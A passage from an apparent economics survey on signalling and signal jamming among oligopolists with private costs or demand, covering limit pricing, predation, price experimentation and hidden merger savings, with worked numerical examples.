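The recalculated upper limit is below the lower limit in every row. Profits don't exceed $\pi^C$ earlier in the game either, because sensitivity would have to be greater than $1 + \gamma/(nv)$, and in the equations for three to ten firms it stays below this level throughout the theorem's range.

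Profits can still exceed the complete-information level when the incentive to signal is stronger than the existence proof allows. Bonatti and colleagues compute an example with two firms, $r = 0.2$, $\sigma = 1$, $A = 5$, $T = 15.44$ and $v = 2$, so that $r\sigma^2/v$ is 0.1. When the average cost is 5, expected profit starts below the complete-information level of 1.1 and rises above it in the middle of the game. When the average cost is 0, expected profit rises towards the complete-information level of 3.9 but stays below it. The recalculated condition is consistent with both charts. With these values of $r$, $\sigma$ and $v$, it implies a late gain only if the average cost is within about 2.6 standard deviations of the demand intercept, and an average cost of 0 is 3.5 standard deviations away.

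Even this example relies on firms being able to produce negative amounts, which is unrealistic. Firms with very high costs do so in the model because strategies are linear and normally distributed costs have no upper limit. Negative outputs are common at the parameters that raise profits, although Bonatti and colleagues point out that other parameters make them as rare as one likes. When the average cost equals the demand intercept, expected output is zero and half of all outputs are negative. Even when the intercept is 2.6 standard deviations of cost above the average cost, about one complete-information output in eight would be negative. A real firm would shut down instead, and nobody has shown that profits would still rise if firms in the model could shut down too.

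If firms never learned anything, each would earn $(A-c)^2/(n+1)^2 + v/4$. When they learn from the price, each earns about $0.31v$ more than this with two firms, and $0.65v$ more with ten, once play has settled. Whether this gain offsets the early losses depends on how long the overproduction lasts and how heavily firms discount the future. Bonatti and colleagues don't calculate the total.

### Market shares that overshoot

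High sensitivity in the middle of the game also gives efficient firms an unusually large market share for a while. Bonatti and colleagues simulate two firms with costs of 1 and 4 when $A = 10$, the average cost is 3, $r = 0.65$, $\sigma = 0.75$, $T = 7.77$ and $v = 2$. They measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squared market shares, and average it over 500 runs.

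If the firms learned nothing and didn't signal, the low-cost firm would have 65% of sales and the index would be 0.54. With complete information, its share would be 80% and the index 0.68. In the simulation, its share soon rises above 80% and then falls. The leader in this model is only showing that its costs are low, but an authority that saw concentration rise quickly in a new market might suspect it of driving out its rival. After the early rise, concentration can fall for a long time if the horizon is long or the firms are patient.

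### Publishing the average cost early

Most of the waste happens at the start, when beliefs are easiest to move. Bonatti and colleagues suggest that a public signal about the industry's average cost could let firms skip this phase. If the signal were as informative as the prices up to some later date, firms would start with the beliefs they would have held at that date and overproduce less. If profits peak above $\pi^C$ in the middle of the game, an imprecise signal could be better for firms than full disclosure or none.

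The signal must come from a source that firms can't influence. Market-share data, as in Spector's model, would give them a new reason to distort output, and an average compiled from unaudited reports would give them a reason to lie. Buyers would also lose the low early prices.

*Forecasting and Manipulating the Forecasts of Others* (Babichenko, 2026) finds a similar benefit from shared information outside oligopoly. Two players each push a common variable towards their own target, and each sees it only through a private noisy signal. Pooling the signals leaves both players better off. The gain is about ten times larger when their targets conflict than when they share one, so most of the gain under conflict comes from the players manipulating each other's beliefs less, rather than from better estimates.

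However, unequal information is sometimes better for both players. When Babichenko makes one player's effort cost four times the other's and fixes the total precision of their two signals, both do best if the lower-cost player gets all the information. The uninformed player then has less reason to fight back. Babichenko's method can handle players who differ in this way because it tracks beliefs about the underlying random shocks instead of beliefs about beliefs, though the results come from numerical solutions.

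### How far the results extend

Bonatti and colleagues need normally distributed costs and linear strategies to keep beliefs tractable. They let a firm consider any deviation, but they don't look for equilibria in which all firms use nonlinear strategies. They also assume that firms are alike before learning their costs. Otherwise the public would need a separate estimate for each firm, and they describe the resulting equations as daunting. The analysis extends more easily to an infinite horizon. If $v/\sigma^2$ is below $4r/(27n)$, equilibria of the finite games converge to an equilibrium of the infinite game as the horizon grows.

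Initial correlation between the firms' costs makes surprisingly little difference. As an outsider learns the average cost from prices, they see the firms' costs as increasingly negatively correlated, because if one firm's cost is above the average, another's must be below it. Starting with negatively correlated costs is therefore like joining the original game partway through, and starting with positively correlated costs is like adding an earlier phase to it.

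The results change more if one firm's cost directly affects another's. Suppose firm $i$'s total cost is its own component plus a fraction of every rival's component. When rivals learn that one firm's costs are low, they infer that their own are low too and expand. Firms therefore have less reason to signal, and if the fraction is 1, so that all firms have the same cost, the incentive reverses. They hold back output at first and expand towards the end, much as an informed stock trader hides good news by buying slowly. In an earlier draft, Bonatti and colleagues point out that this case is equivalent to one in which costs are known and each firm has private information about the strength of demand.

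Bernhardt and Taub compare private and shared information in a model where two firms respond to a noisy signal of the current price. Firms respond more strongly to private news about their own costs than to private news about common demand, so prices reveal more about costs. When a firm expands because its costs have fallen, its rival cuts back on noticing this, which encourages the firm to expand further. If the firm expands on good news about common demand instead, the rival also expands once it learns the news, which discourages the first firm.

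This feedback can also eliminate the equilibrium. There is one linear equilibrium when private uncertainty is small relative to the noise in the price signal, and there are two when it is larger. In one of the two, firms respond cautiously to their own costs, so prices reveal little and rivals hardly react. In the other, firms respond strongly, prices reveal a lot, and rivals' reactions justify the strong response. With still more private uncertainty, no linear equilibrium exists. In Bernhardt and Taub's model, firms give up profit to influence a rival and benefit from that influence in the same period, so the breakdown doesn't depend on a long horizon. Neither model yields a prediction when firms have the most to learn from prices and the strongest reasons to distort them.

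## Learning about demand: misleading rivals and experimenting

The strength of demand usually matters to every firm in the market, whereas each firm's costs are its own. A firm that learns about demand therefore learns about its own profits as well as its rivals' plans. How it tries to influence what rivals learn depends on whether they can see its output.

### When nobody knows demand and outputs are hidden

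Riordan (1985), in *Imperfect Information and Dynamic Conjectural Variations*, studied firms that set quantities in each of two periods and observe prices, but not demand or one another's past outputs. Strong demand tends to persist, so a low price makes firms pessimistic about future demand. Each firm therefore expects that producing more now, by lowering the price, will lead its rivals to produce less later. This is signal jamming, which an established firm can also use to drive out a rival, as discussed below.

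A small example, not Riordan's own, shows how this affects profits. Two firms face the same unknown demand in both periods and weight the periods equally. The demand intercept less marginal cost, $A$, has mean $a$ and variance $s$. If the firms never saw a price, each would produce $a/3$ and earn an expected $a^2/9$ per period.

Suppose instead that both see the first price, and that firm 1 secretly produces $x$ units more than firm 2 expects. The price falls by $x$, and firm 2 infers that the intercept is $A - x$. In the second period it produces $(A-x)/3$. Firm 1 knows the true $A$, so its best reply is $A/3 + x/6$ and its profit is the square of that. Starting from $x = 0$, each hidden unit raises its expected second-period profit by $a/9$. Adding this to the usual first-period condition gives

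$$a - 3q + \frac{a}{9} = 0, \qquad q = \frac{10a}{27}.$$

Each firm produces $10a/27$ instead of $9a/27$. Its first-period profit is $70a^2/729$ instead of $81a^2/729$, even though both firms foresee the extra output and infer demand correctly. Knowing demand in the second period is worth $s/9$. Learning therefore raises profits, compared with never seeing the price, only if

$$\frac{s}{a^2} > \frac{11}{81},$$

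which means that the standard deviation of demand must exceed 37% of $a$. Compared with complete information from the start, learning always lowers profits.

Learning about demand from the price raises firms' profits only if they are very uncertain about demand, and otherwise lowers them. If the demand intercept averages 100 and each unit costs 10 to make, the firms produce 33.3 units each instead of 30, and the intercept's standard deviation has to exceed 33 for learning to raise profits. In a market one standard deviation weaker than average, the first-period price would then be almost zero.

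Patience makes little difference to the threshold, which is $(9+2\delta)/81$ for a discount factor of $\delta$ and so never falls below one ninth. The persistence of demand shocks matters more. If only half of any departure from average demand carries over to the next period, the standard deviation has to exceed 50% of $a$, because the temptation to mislead halves while the value of the information falls by three quarters.

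Adding firms raises the threshold quickly. The table repeats the calculation for larger markets.

| Number of firms | Extra output in the first period | Fall in first-period profit | Standard deviation needed, as a share of $a$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11.1% | 13.6% | 37% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 29.7% | 54% |
| 5 | 11.1% | 50.6% | 71% |
| 10 | 7.4% | 72.5% | 85% |

As with signalling about costs, a similar percentage of extra output destroys more of the profit when margins are thinner.

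### Why price-setting firms do the opposite

Now suppose each firm sets a price and sells $A - p_i + p_j/2$ units at no cost. It sees its own sales but not its rival's price. If firm 1 secretly raises its price by 1, firm 2 sells half a unit more than it otherwise would. Firm 2 concludes that demand is stronger than it is and raises its own price by 1/3 next period, which helps firm 1. Under price competition, a firm therefore benefits from making its rival more optimistic about demand.

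The same steps as before give a first-period price of $20a/27$ instead of $18a/27$, and a first-period profit of $340a^2/729$ instead of $324a^2/729$. Knowing demand in the second period adds another $4s/9$ to profits, so learning raises profits however uncertain demand is. Profits exceed those under complete information from the start if the standard deviation of demand is below 22% of $a$, because the higher first-period price adds more to profits than knowing demand one period sooner would.

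### When each firm has its own demand curve

With differentiated products, a firm's output affects what rivals infer about more than one demand curve. *Duopoly Signal Jamming* (Mirman, Samuelson and Urbano, 1992) studies a model in which an unknown parameter affects each firm's demand, and the firms see noisy prices but not each other's quantities. Each firm wants to influence beliefs about both demand curves, but these two aims conflict.

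Suppose, for example, that each firm's price equals its own demand intercept, minus its own output, minus half its rival's output. If firm 1 secretly makes one more unit, its own price falls by 1 and firm 2's price falls by 0.5. Firm 2 infers that its own intercept is lower by 0.5, which leads it to cut its next output by 0.27. It also infers that firm 1's intercept is lower by 1, so it expects firm 1 to produce less in future, which leads it to raise its output by 0.13. On balance firm 2 cuts its output, so firm 1 gains from overproducing.

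But suppose firm 2's demand is known almost with certainty. Firm 2 then blames chance for its own low price and learns only about firm 1's demand. If firm 1 overproduced, firm 2 would expand, so firm 1 does better to hold output down, which makes its own product look popular. Mirman, Samuelson and Urbano find that symmetric firms raise their outputs, while a firm whose rival's demand is nearly certain may lower its own.

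### When rivals can see each other's output

Firms often find out how much their rivals produced. A firm that sees a low price and knows its rival's output was high will not mistake the effect of that output for weak demand. Mirman, Samuelson and Schlee (1991), in *Strategic information manipulation in duopolies*, show that firms then cannot push a rival's belief in a chosen direction. They can still change how much everyone learns by choosing outputs at which the price is more or less informative. Economists call this experimentation when a firm gives up current profit to do it.

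In their model, two firms sell the same product for two periods. Demand follows one of two possible curves, and random shocks to the price keep the firms from telling at once which it is. Firms experiment only if their output affects how informative the price is. Parallel curves are equally far apart at every output, so the price is equally informative whatever the firms produce. This is why Mirman and Urbano (1988), in *Asymmetric Information and Endogenous Signalling*, found that an uninformed firm does not experiment when only the intercept is unknown.

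The information must also affect what firms do next, and whether it does depends on how many firms there are. Mirman, Samuelson and Schlee give an example in which the price is either $60 - 10Q$ or $27 - Q^2$, where $Q$ is total output and costs are zero. A monopolist would produce 3 units in either case, so it has no reason to find out which curve is right. Two competing firms would each produce 2 units on the first curve and 1.84 on the second, so they have a reason to find out. If the second curve is $32 - Q^2$ instead, the competing firms would each produce 2 units in either case, and only the monopolist would experiment. Firms that start to collude may therefore start or stop experimenting, although they know no more about demand than before.

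When both possible demand curves are straight lines and the firms start with the same beliefs, information has positive value unless the lines meet the quantity axis at the same point. When information has value, firms shift output toward quantities where the lines are farther apart.

Suppose the price is $100 - Q$ or $100 - 2Q$ with equal probability, again net of cost. A firm that expects the average slope earns 741 per period, while one that knows the slope earns 833 on average, so the knowledge is worth 93. The gap between the two possible prices grows as output rises. If random shocks shift the price by up to 50 in either direction, with all shifts equally likely, the price reveals the slope with probability $Q/100$ and otherwise gives no information about it.

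Each firm produces 22.4 units instead of the 22.2 that would maximise its current profit. This lowers each firm's current profit by 7.0 and raises the chance of learning from 44.4% to 44.9%, which is worth only 0.4. Experimenting hurts the firms jointly because an extra unit gives the firm that makes it information worth 0.93 but lowers its rival's profit by about 33 by reducing the price. Learning still raises two-period profits by about 35, nearly all of it from information the firms would have obtained without experimenting.

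Experimentation can also raise current profits. If the demand curve is steeper when demand is strong than when it is weak, the two curves converge as output rises, and firms have to produce less to tell them apart. When both firms produce less, their output moves closer to what a cartel would choose.

### When firms prefer not to learn

Competing firms may change their output to make the price less informative when information would hurt them. In one example from Mirman and colleagues, demand is curved and a firm's next-period profit rises with the square root of the expected value of an unknown parameter. If the parameter is equally likely to be 1 or 9, the square root averages 2 when firms know the parameter, but is 2.24 when they know only its average of 5. So both firms cut their first-period output, because lower output makes the price less informative.

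Linear demand can produce the same result if the firms disagree about demand. In another of their examples, the slope is either 1 or 5. Firm 1 gives the flatter slope a probability of two thirds, but firm 2 gives it only one twelfth and is so pessimistic that it produces nothing. With the demand intercept scaled to 100, firm 1 expects to earn 1,071 next period if the price reveals nothing, since it will still have the market to itself. If the price reveals the slope, firm 2 will start producing whichever slope is right, and firm 1 expects to earn only 815. Firm 1 therefore cuts output to keep firm 2 from learning the slope, even though it would like to know the slope itself.

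Visible output can therefore affect profits in more varied ways than hidden output. In a symmetric market with one unknown demand level, firms overproduce when output is hidden. When output is visible, it can rise or fall, depending on the shape of demand and on whether firms want to learn. Mirman and colleagues also warn that an equilibrium in which firms choose definite outputs may not exist, because the value of information can make profit rise and fall several times as output increases. They prove that an equilibrium exists under mild conditions, but only by allowing firms to randomise.

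### Price differences as experiments

Price-setting firms may know total demand but not how readily customers switch between them. Suppose each of two firms sells 50 units when their prices are equal and loses $\theta$ units for each unit by which its price exceeds its rival's. Costs are zero, and $\theta$ is 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability. If the firms know $\theta$, each charges $50/\theta$ and earns 5,000 or 1,667, which averages 3,333. If they know only that $\theta$ averages 1, each charges 50 and earns 2,500, so knowing $\theta$ is worth 833 to each firm on average. But when both charge 50, each sells 50 units whatever $\theta$ is, so neither learns anything about $\theta$ from its sales.

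The firms can learn only if they charge different prices. A firm that charges $d$ more or less than 50 loses $d^2$ in current profit on average. The information from a small gap is also roughly proportional to $d^2$, so small experiments are worthwhile only if the information is valuable enough relative to the noise in sales. A firm gains customers when its rival raises its price and loses them when its rival cuts it, so each would prefer the other to create the gap by charging more.

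Harrington (1995), in *Experimentation and Learning in a Differentiated-Products Duopoly*, finds that firms selling close substitutes set their prices further apart to learn more about how customers view the products. Firms with highly differentiated products set their prices closer together, because they prefer to reveal less.

In *Price Dispersion and Learning in a Dynamic Differentiated-Goods Duopoly* (Keller and Rady, 2003), customers' sensitivity to price differences changes over time, so firms never finish learning about it. Periods when the firms charge different prices recur in cycles. These periods are most likely when sensitivity is moderately variable, presumably because firms have little left to learn if it hardly ever changes, and what they learn soon becomes useless if it changes constantly. Firms earn more if they can coordinate their pricing, which need not hurt consumers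 if they are sufficiently impatient. Prices that differ between similar products, or that move in a coordinated way, are therefore not by themselves evidence of a cartel.

### When one firm already knows demand

Suppose firm 1 knows the demand intercept, and firm 2 knows only its mean $a$ and variance $s$. If the firms compete in quantities for one period and have no costs, the formulas of Mirman and Urbano imply that firm 1 earns $a^2/9 + s/4$ on average and firm 2 earns $a^2/9$. If firm 2 also learns demand, each earns $a^2/9 + s/9$ on average. The informed firm loses $5s/36$ and its rival gains $4s/36$, so their combined profit falls. With private costs, by contrast, a firm gains when its rival learns its cost.

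An informed firm wants its rival to think demand is weak. If the rival sees only the price, the firm can encourage this belief by producing more. If the rival sees the firm's output, high output suggests that the firm knows demand is strong, so the firm has to produce less. As Mirman and Urbano observe, the direction of the distortion depends on what the firm chooses and which signal its rival sees.

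Gal-Or (1987), in *First Mover Disadvantages with Private Information*, studied a leader that produces first and a follower that sees the leader's output and responds. When both firms know demand, the leader has the advantage because it can claim a large share of the market and leave the follower to cut back. When only the leader knows demand, it produces less to suggest that demand is weak. The follower still infers demand correctly, and under a wide range of conditions it earns more than the leader.

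Janssen and Maasland (1997), in *On the Unique D1 Equilibrium in the Stackelberg Model with Asymmetric Information*, solve a version in which the price is $A$ minus total output, costs are zero and $A$ can lie anywhere up to a maximum $H$. A follower that sees the leader produce $q$ and infers an intercept of $\hat A(q)$ will produce $(\hat A(q) - q)/2$. The leader takes into account that each extra unit raises $\hat A$. Requiring the follower's inference to be correct gives

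$$A = 2q\left(1 + \ln\frac{H}{2q}\right).$$

At the highest demand the leader produces $H/2$, as it would if the follower knew demand, because the follower cannot think demand is any stronger. At every lower level the leader produces less than it would if the follower knew demand. The leader earns less than the follower whenever $A$ is below $3H/(2\sqrt e)$, or about 91% of the maximum, regardless of how likely each level of demand is. Janssen and Maasland select this equilibrium using a stricter version of the intuitive criterion. Gal-Or showed that there are many equilibria without some such restriction.

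For example, let $H$ be 100 and the actual intercept 73.6.

| | Leader's output | Follower's output | Leader's profit | Follower's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both know demand | 36.8 | 18.4 | 677 | 338 |
| Only the leader knows demand | 18.4 | 27.6 | 507 | 761 |

The leader's restraint raises the firms' combined profit by a quarter, but the follower's profit rises by more than that total increase, so the leader earns less. The leader would sometimes be better off if it could commit to ignoring its information about demand, or could prove what it knew.

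Moving last is not always better than moving early, since firms in the middle also have to send signals. In Shinkai (2000), *Second mover disadvantages in a three-player Stackelberg game with private information*, three firms each have their own signal about demand, and the second to move earns the least while the third earns the most. In the three-firm model of *Simultaneous and Sequential Competition With Asymmetric Information and Externalities*, the ranking depends on how precise the signals are, and the leader does best when the second firm's signal is more precise than its own.

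Under price competition, an informed firm wants its rival to think demand is strong. In *Price Setting in a Differentiated-Product Duopoly with Asymmetric Information about Demand* (Ropero, 2014), the informed firm can either exploit its knowledge now or mislead its rival into expecting high demand and earn more later. Under certain conditions, prices rise with the uninformed firm's uncertainty.

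Caminal (1990), in *A Dynamic Duopoly Model with Asymmetric Information*, finds that private information in a two-period pricing game raises the expected profits of every type of firm above their complete-information level. A small probability that a firm is a "bad" type affects profits, while a small probability that it is a "good" type hardly does.

An example with private demand shows how this can happen. Each firm's sales equal its own demand level, which is either 100 or 110, minus its price plus half its rival's price. Costs are zero. A firm with weak demand wants its rival to think its demand is strong, because the rival would then charge more. If nearly all firms are weak, they charge their usual 66.7, and the rare strong firm's higher price barely affects the average. If nearly all are strong, each must still charge enough to distinguish itself from the rare weak firm, so they charge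 75.7 instead of 73.3, and each earns 5,460 instead of 5,378 in the first period. This result relies on the same suspicious beliefs as under quantity competition, but here they raise profits.

### Private news about costs and about demand

Bernhardt and Taub's model, described earlier, includes public news as well as private news about costs and common demand. Their two firms choose supply schedules, which specify an output for each possible preliminary price, so they in effect respond to a noisy signal of the final price. Bernhardt and Taub avoid two separate periods because, they argue, a model in which a firm pays for its manipulation in one period and benefits only in the next exaggerates its incentive to manipulate. This argument is relevant to the break-even calculation above.

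In equilibrium, each firm's output is a weighted sum of the pieces of news. The weights depend on a number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, which is higher when the price signal is more informative. The table lists the weights, calculated from their formulas. Each weight is the change in one firm's output when that piece of news rises by 1.

| What changes | Everyone knows everything | Price reveals nothing ($\lambda = 0$) | Price is informative ($\lambda = 0.5$) |
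|---|---|---|---|
| Publicly known demand | +0.33 | +0.33 | +0.38 |
| Common demand, seen only by this firm | +0.33 | +0.50 | +0.50 |
| Common demand, seen only by the rival | +0.33 | 0 | +0.17 |
| This firm's own cost | −0.67 | −0.50 | −0.75 |
| The rival's cost | +0.33 | 0 | +0.25 |

Firms overproduce in response to publicly known demand, as in Riordan's model, because the lower price makes rivals think the market is less profitable. They do this more when the price is more informative, because rivals then respond to it more. Firms also treat what they learn from the price like public news, since the rival that had the information can predict what they will learn.

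A firm that alone sees a rise in common demand expands its output by half the rise, as a monopolist would, however informative the price is. When a firm privately learns that its own cost has changed, the two firms' combined output changes by half as much. If the cost has risen, more informative prices make that firm cut its output further, but its rival offsets the extra cut, so the combined output stays the same.

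These formulas also give expected profits, which Bernhardt and Taub do not report. Write $a$ for publicly known demand less cost. If each firm has private news only about its own cost, with variance $v$, then at $\lambda = 0.5$ it earns $0.094a^2 + 0.438v$. If prices revealed nothing it would earn $0.111a^2 + 0.250v$. Learning therefore raises profits if the standard deviation of costs exceeds about 30% of $a$. (The model lets outputs be negative, which would happen about 6% of the time at that point.)

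If the private news is instead about common demand, with variance $s$ for each firm's news, learning lowers profits for any $s$. At $\lambda = 0.5$, a firm earns $0.094a^2 + 0.194s$, compared with $0.111a^2 + 0.250s$ when prices reveal nothing. Firms produce too much given what is publicly known about demand, and each loses part of the advantage of its private news. Learning what a rival knows about demand leads both firms to expand in the same good markets, rather than shifting production to the lower-cost firm as learning about costs does.

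When shocks last for many periods, firms have more reason to manipulate rivals' beliefs, since a rival misled today may also produce less tomorrow. As rivals learn more about old shocks, a firm responds more strongly to old shocks to its own costs and less strongly to old demand shocks that only it saw at first.

*Signal-jamming in the frequency domain* (Taub 2023) examines the timing of output in such a market, with private and public demand shocks but no costs. With full information, output and price would be equally persistent, since both would follow demand. When firms have private information, they produce extra output in response to public shocks and spread it over time to disguise what they know. This makes output far more persistent than under full information, and price less persistent. In the extreme, today's price does not help predict tomorrow's, even though demand changes slowly.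 An economist who saw such prices might wrongly conclude that demand was unpredictable, because the firms' efforts to hide their information had removed the pattern.

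## When only one firm has a secret: entry deterrence and hidden merger savings

An established monopolist (the incumbent) usually knows its own costs better than a firm considering entry does. Limit pricing means charging less than the monopoly price to make entry look unattractive. An entrant that already knew the incumbent's costs would ignore this price, because its profit depends on competition after it enters. Milgrom and Roberts (1982) showed in *Limit Pricing and Entry under Incomplete Information* that limit pricing can still occur if the entrant doesn't know those costs, because a low price can then be evidence of low costs.

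### A low price as evidence of low costs

Suppose an incumbent sells in two periods and weights their profits equally. In each period, the price is 100 minus total output. The incumbent's unit cost is 22 or 40 with equal probability. After seeing the first-period price, a second firm with a unit cost of 52 can pay 100 to enter. If it enters, it learns the incumbent's cost and the two firms compete on quantity.

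| | Incumbent's cost is 22 | Incumbent's cost is 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Monopoly price | 61 | 70 |
| Monopoly profit | 1,521 | 900 |
| Incumbent's profit after entry | 1,296 | 576 |
| Entrant's profit before the entry cost | 36 | 144 |

The entrant recovers its entry cost of 100 only if the incumbent has high costs. With linear demand, an incumbent that charges $x$ less than its monopoly price loses $x^2$. If low-cost incumbents charged their monopoly price of 61, a high-cost incumbent, whose monopoly price is 70, could copy them at a cost of 81 and keep the 324 that it would otherwise lose to the entrant. A low-cost incumbent therefore has to charge 52, which is 18 below the high-cost monopoly price, to make copying cost 324. This costs it 81, which is less than the 225 it would lose if the entrant came in. A high-cost incumbent can't profitably hide its costs, so it charges 70.

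In this separating equilibrium, the entrant stays out when it sees a price of 52 and enters when it sees 70, just as it would if it knew the incumbent's cost. The low price only stops the entrant from mistaking a low-cost incumbent for a high-cost one, and deters no profitable entry. Buyers gain about 392 from the low price in the first period.

Bagwell and Ramey (1988), in *Advertising and limit pricing*, let the incumbent signal with advertising as well as price. They found that a low-cost incumbent behaves like an unthreatened monopolist with even lower costs. The price of 52, for example, is what a monopolist with a cost of 4 would charge. The low-cost incumbent therefore advertises more if advertising raises demand, because extra sales are worth more to a low-cost firm. It spends nothing on advertising that leaves demand unchanged, since this would cost a high-cost firm just as much.

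These models assume that the entrant discovers the incumbent's cost on entering. If it doesn't, the incumbent must also consider how its price will affect competition after entry. Bagwell and Ramey report from their related work that this concern raises the pre-entry price if the firms will compete on price and lowers it if they will compete on quantity, which matches the incentives of established rivals.

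### When the entrant learns nothing

If the incumbent is equally likely to be either type, the entrant expects to earn 90 after entry, which doesn't cover its entry cost, so it stays out unless it learns more. This means there is also a pooling equilibrium in which both types charge 61. The high-cost incumbent gives up 81 in profit in the first period to keep 324 in the second, and it deters an entrant that would have made a profit.

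The table compares total profits over both periods. The last column is the entrant's average profit after paying to enter.

| | Low-cost incumbent | High-cost incumbent | Entrant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entrant knows the incumbent's cost | 3,042 | 1,476 | 22 |
| Entrant can't see the first price | 3,042 | 1,800 | 0 |
| Separating equilibrium | 2,961 | 1,476 | 22 |
| Pooling equilibrium | 3,042 | 1,719 | 0 |

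If the entrant learns the incumbent's cost from its price, the entrant earns more and both types of incumbent earn less than if the entrant couldn't see the price. Under pooling, the entrant learns nothing, but the high-cost incumbent still loses 81 because charging 70 would reveal its cost.

The result changes if the entrant starts out more optimistic. Suppose only three incumbents in ten have low costs. An entrant that couldn't see the price would then always enter and expect to earn 11.6. If the price reveals the incumbent's cost, the entrant earns 30.8 on average, a low-cost incumbent earns 2,961 instead of 2,817, and a high-cost incumbent still earns 1,476. The low-cost incumbent now gains from signalling because it prevents entry that would otherwise happen. Bagwell and Ramey show that pooling is impossible in this case. If both types charged the same price, the entrant would enter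 anyway, so each type would do better to charge its own monopoly price.

Pooling survives the intuitive criterion here, although it didn't in Spector's model of two established firms. In his model, a low-cost firm gains by proving its cost because its rival then produces less. Here, if the entrant is already staying out, the incumbent gains nothing more by proving its cost. Bagwell (2006), in *Signaling and Entry Deterrence*, shows that this result depends on the entrant's all-or-nothing response. If the entrant has private information about its own entry cost, the chance of entry, as the incumbent sees it, rises smoothly with the probability the entrant assigns to the incumbent having high costs. A low-cost incumbent then always gains by proving its cost, and only separation satisfies the criterion.

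Bagwell restores pooling by making the incumbent's patience private information too. Managers may care mostly about current profit, for instance because they fear a takeover, and outsiders can't easily tell. In the example above, a low-cost incumbent would give up 81 in the first period to protect 225 in the second only if it weighted the second period at least 0.36 times as heavily as the first. A less patient one would not cut its price far enough to distinguish itself from a patient incumbent with high costs. In some of Bagwell's equilibria, these two types charge the same low price, and the patient high-cost incumbent deters entry that would have been profitable.

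Uncertainty about an incumbent's costs can also cause too much entry. Bagwell finds equilibria in which an impatient low-cost incumbent charges more than its monopoly price and sometimes attracts an entrant that loses money. The incumbent keeps its price high because the entrant might take any other price as proof of high costs. Roberts and Milgrom also find that entry can be less likely, equally likely or more likely than under complete information.

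### Two incumbents with the same secret

Kyle Bagwell and Garey Ramey (1991), in *Oligopoly Limit Pricing*, studied incumbents that share private information about an industry-wide cost, and an entrant that sees both their prices. Suppose the incumbents signal that entry would be unprofitable by charging prices they wouldn't otherwise choose. If one of them moves its price slightly towards the level that maximizes its short-run profit, the entrant sees one expected price and one unexpected price. If the entrant assumes that only one firm has departed from its strategy, it will still infer from the expected price that entry would be unprofitable, and stay out.

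Each incumbent can therefore stop distorting its price without changing what the entrant believes. In the separating equilibrium that remains, both charge their complete-information prices and the entrant learns the truth at no cost to them. This argument doesn't rule out pooling equilibria, because in those the other incumbent's price is uninformative.

### Predation by signal jamming

An incumbent can also depress the early profits of an entrant already in the market to try to discourage it, as in Fudenberg and Tirole's model.

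The following example, which is not from the paper, shows the effect of a secret price cut. Under normal competition, the entrant would earn $\theta$ in each of two periods. Neither firm knows $\theta$, which is equally likely to be anywhere between −100 and 100. The incumbent can secretly cut its price in the first period, which lowers the entrant's profit by $x$ and costs the incumbent $x^2/50$. The entrant sees only its own profit and leaves if it infers that $\theta$ is negative. The incumbent gains 400 if the entrant leaves.

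Each unexpected unit of $x$ raises the probability that the entrant leaves by 1/200, which is worth 2 to the incumbent. The incumbent therefore cuts its price until another unit would cost it 2, which happens at $x = 50$. The entrant anticipates this, adds 50 to its observed profit and infers $\theta$ correctly, so it leaves half the time, as it would if there were no predation and it expected none. If the incumbent instead competed normally, it would save 50, but the entrant would still add 50 to its observed profit, overestimate $\theta$ by 50 and leave only a quarter of the time, which would cost the incumbent 100.

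The price cut doesn't make the entrant more likely to leave, but it can keep the entrant from entering. Without predation, the entrant expects to earn nothing in the first period and 25 in the second, since it stays only if $\theta$ is positive. If it expects predation, it expects to lose 50 in the first period, which is more than the 25 it would gain in the second, so it does better to stay out.

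Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, give a different reason for predation. An incumbent that faces several possible entrants may fight the early ones at a loss to build a reputation that deters later ones. Signal jamming can occur with a single entrant, and it does not require the entrant to be unsure what kind of incumbent it faces.

### Airlines under threat from Southwest

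An incumbent can face a threat of entry for years, but if its cost never changed, it would need to signal that cost only once. In *A Model of Dynamic Limit Pricing*, Sweeting, Roberts and Gedge (2020) let the incumbent's cost change over time, as in Mester's model, so it has to keep signalling. Their model has a unique equilibrium under a refinement of beliefs, and it can produce large price cuts.

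The price cuts are large because an efficient entrant would reduce the incumbent's profit permanently. If the entrant in the two-type example would compete for four periods instead of one, a high-cost incumbent would gain 1,296 by deterring it. A low-cost incumbent would then have to charge 34 rather than 52 to distinguish itself. By contrast, when established firms signal to one another about changing costs, each signal affects only the next period's prices.

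In *How do Incumbents Respond to the Threat of Entry?*, Goolsbee and Syverson (2005) studied the expansion of Southwest, an American low-cost airline. They looked at routes where Southwest had begun to serve the airports at both ends but didn't yet fly between them, which made it much more likely to start the route soon. They compared incumbents' fares around these dates to separate the response to the threat of entry from the response to actual competition, and found that incumbents cut fares significantly even before Southwest entered.

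Sweeting and colleagues report in their paper on pricing with private costs that incumbents cut prices by about 15% on some threatened routes. In the 2020 study, the calibrated limit-pricing model predicted a pattern of price changes across routes similar to the one in the data. Comparing these patterns is more informative than looking at the average cut, because an incumbent has little reason to signal on a route where entry is very unlikely or almost certain.

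A fare cut before Southwest enters is not enough to establish limit pricing, because other explanations are possible. The incumbent might cut fares to win loyal customers before Southwest arrives, which would make sense even if it could not keep Southwest out. It might add capacity to commit itself to tougher competition later, and charge less to fill the extra seats. Some passengers might already be able to fly Southwest between the two airports with a change of planes, in which case the incumbent would be responding to existing competition. Southwest might also choose airports where costs are falling for every airline.

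### Why a merged firm may hide its savings

Merging firms often tell competition authorities that the merger will cut their costs and so lower prices. Outsiders can't easily check whether costs actually fall. Harrington (2021) shows in *There may be no pass through of a merger-related cost efficiency* that when firms compete on price, a merged firm may lower its costs but still price as though it hadn't. If it cut its price, its rivals would infer that its costs had fallen, expect low prices in future and cut their own.

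In his equilibrium, the merged firm charges what it would charge under complete information if it had made no saving, and its rivals set their best short-run prices in response. If it ever charges less, the rivals conclude that it has made the saving and permanently switch to the lower prices that would follow if everyone knew about the saving.

Write $\pi^P$ for the profit that a merged firm with the saving earns each period while it hides it. If the firm instead charges its best short-run price, it earns $\pi^D$ for one period, before its rivals react, and $\pi^R$ in every period after that. Hiding the saving is worthwhile if

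$$\frac{\pi^P}{1-\delta} \;\ge\; \pi^D + \frac{\delta\,\pi^R}{1-\delta}, \qquad\text{or}\qquad \delta \;\ge\; \delta^* = \frac{\pi^D - \pi^P}{\pi^D - \pi^R}.$$

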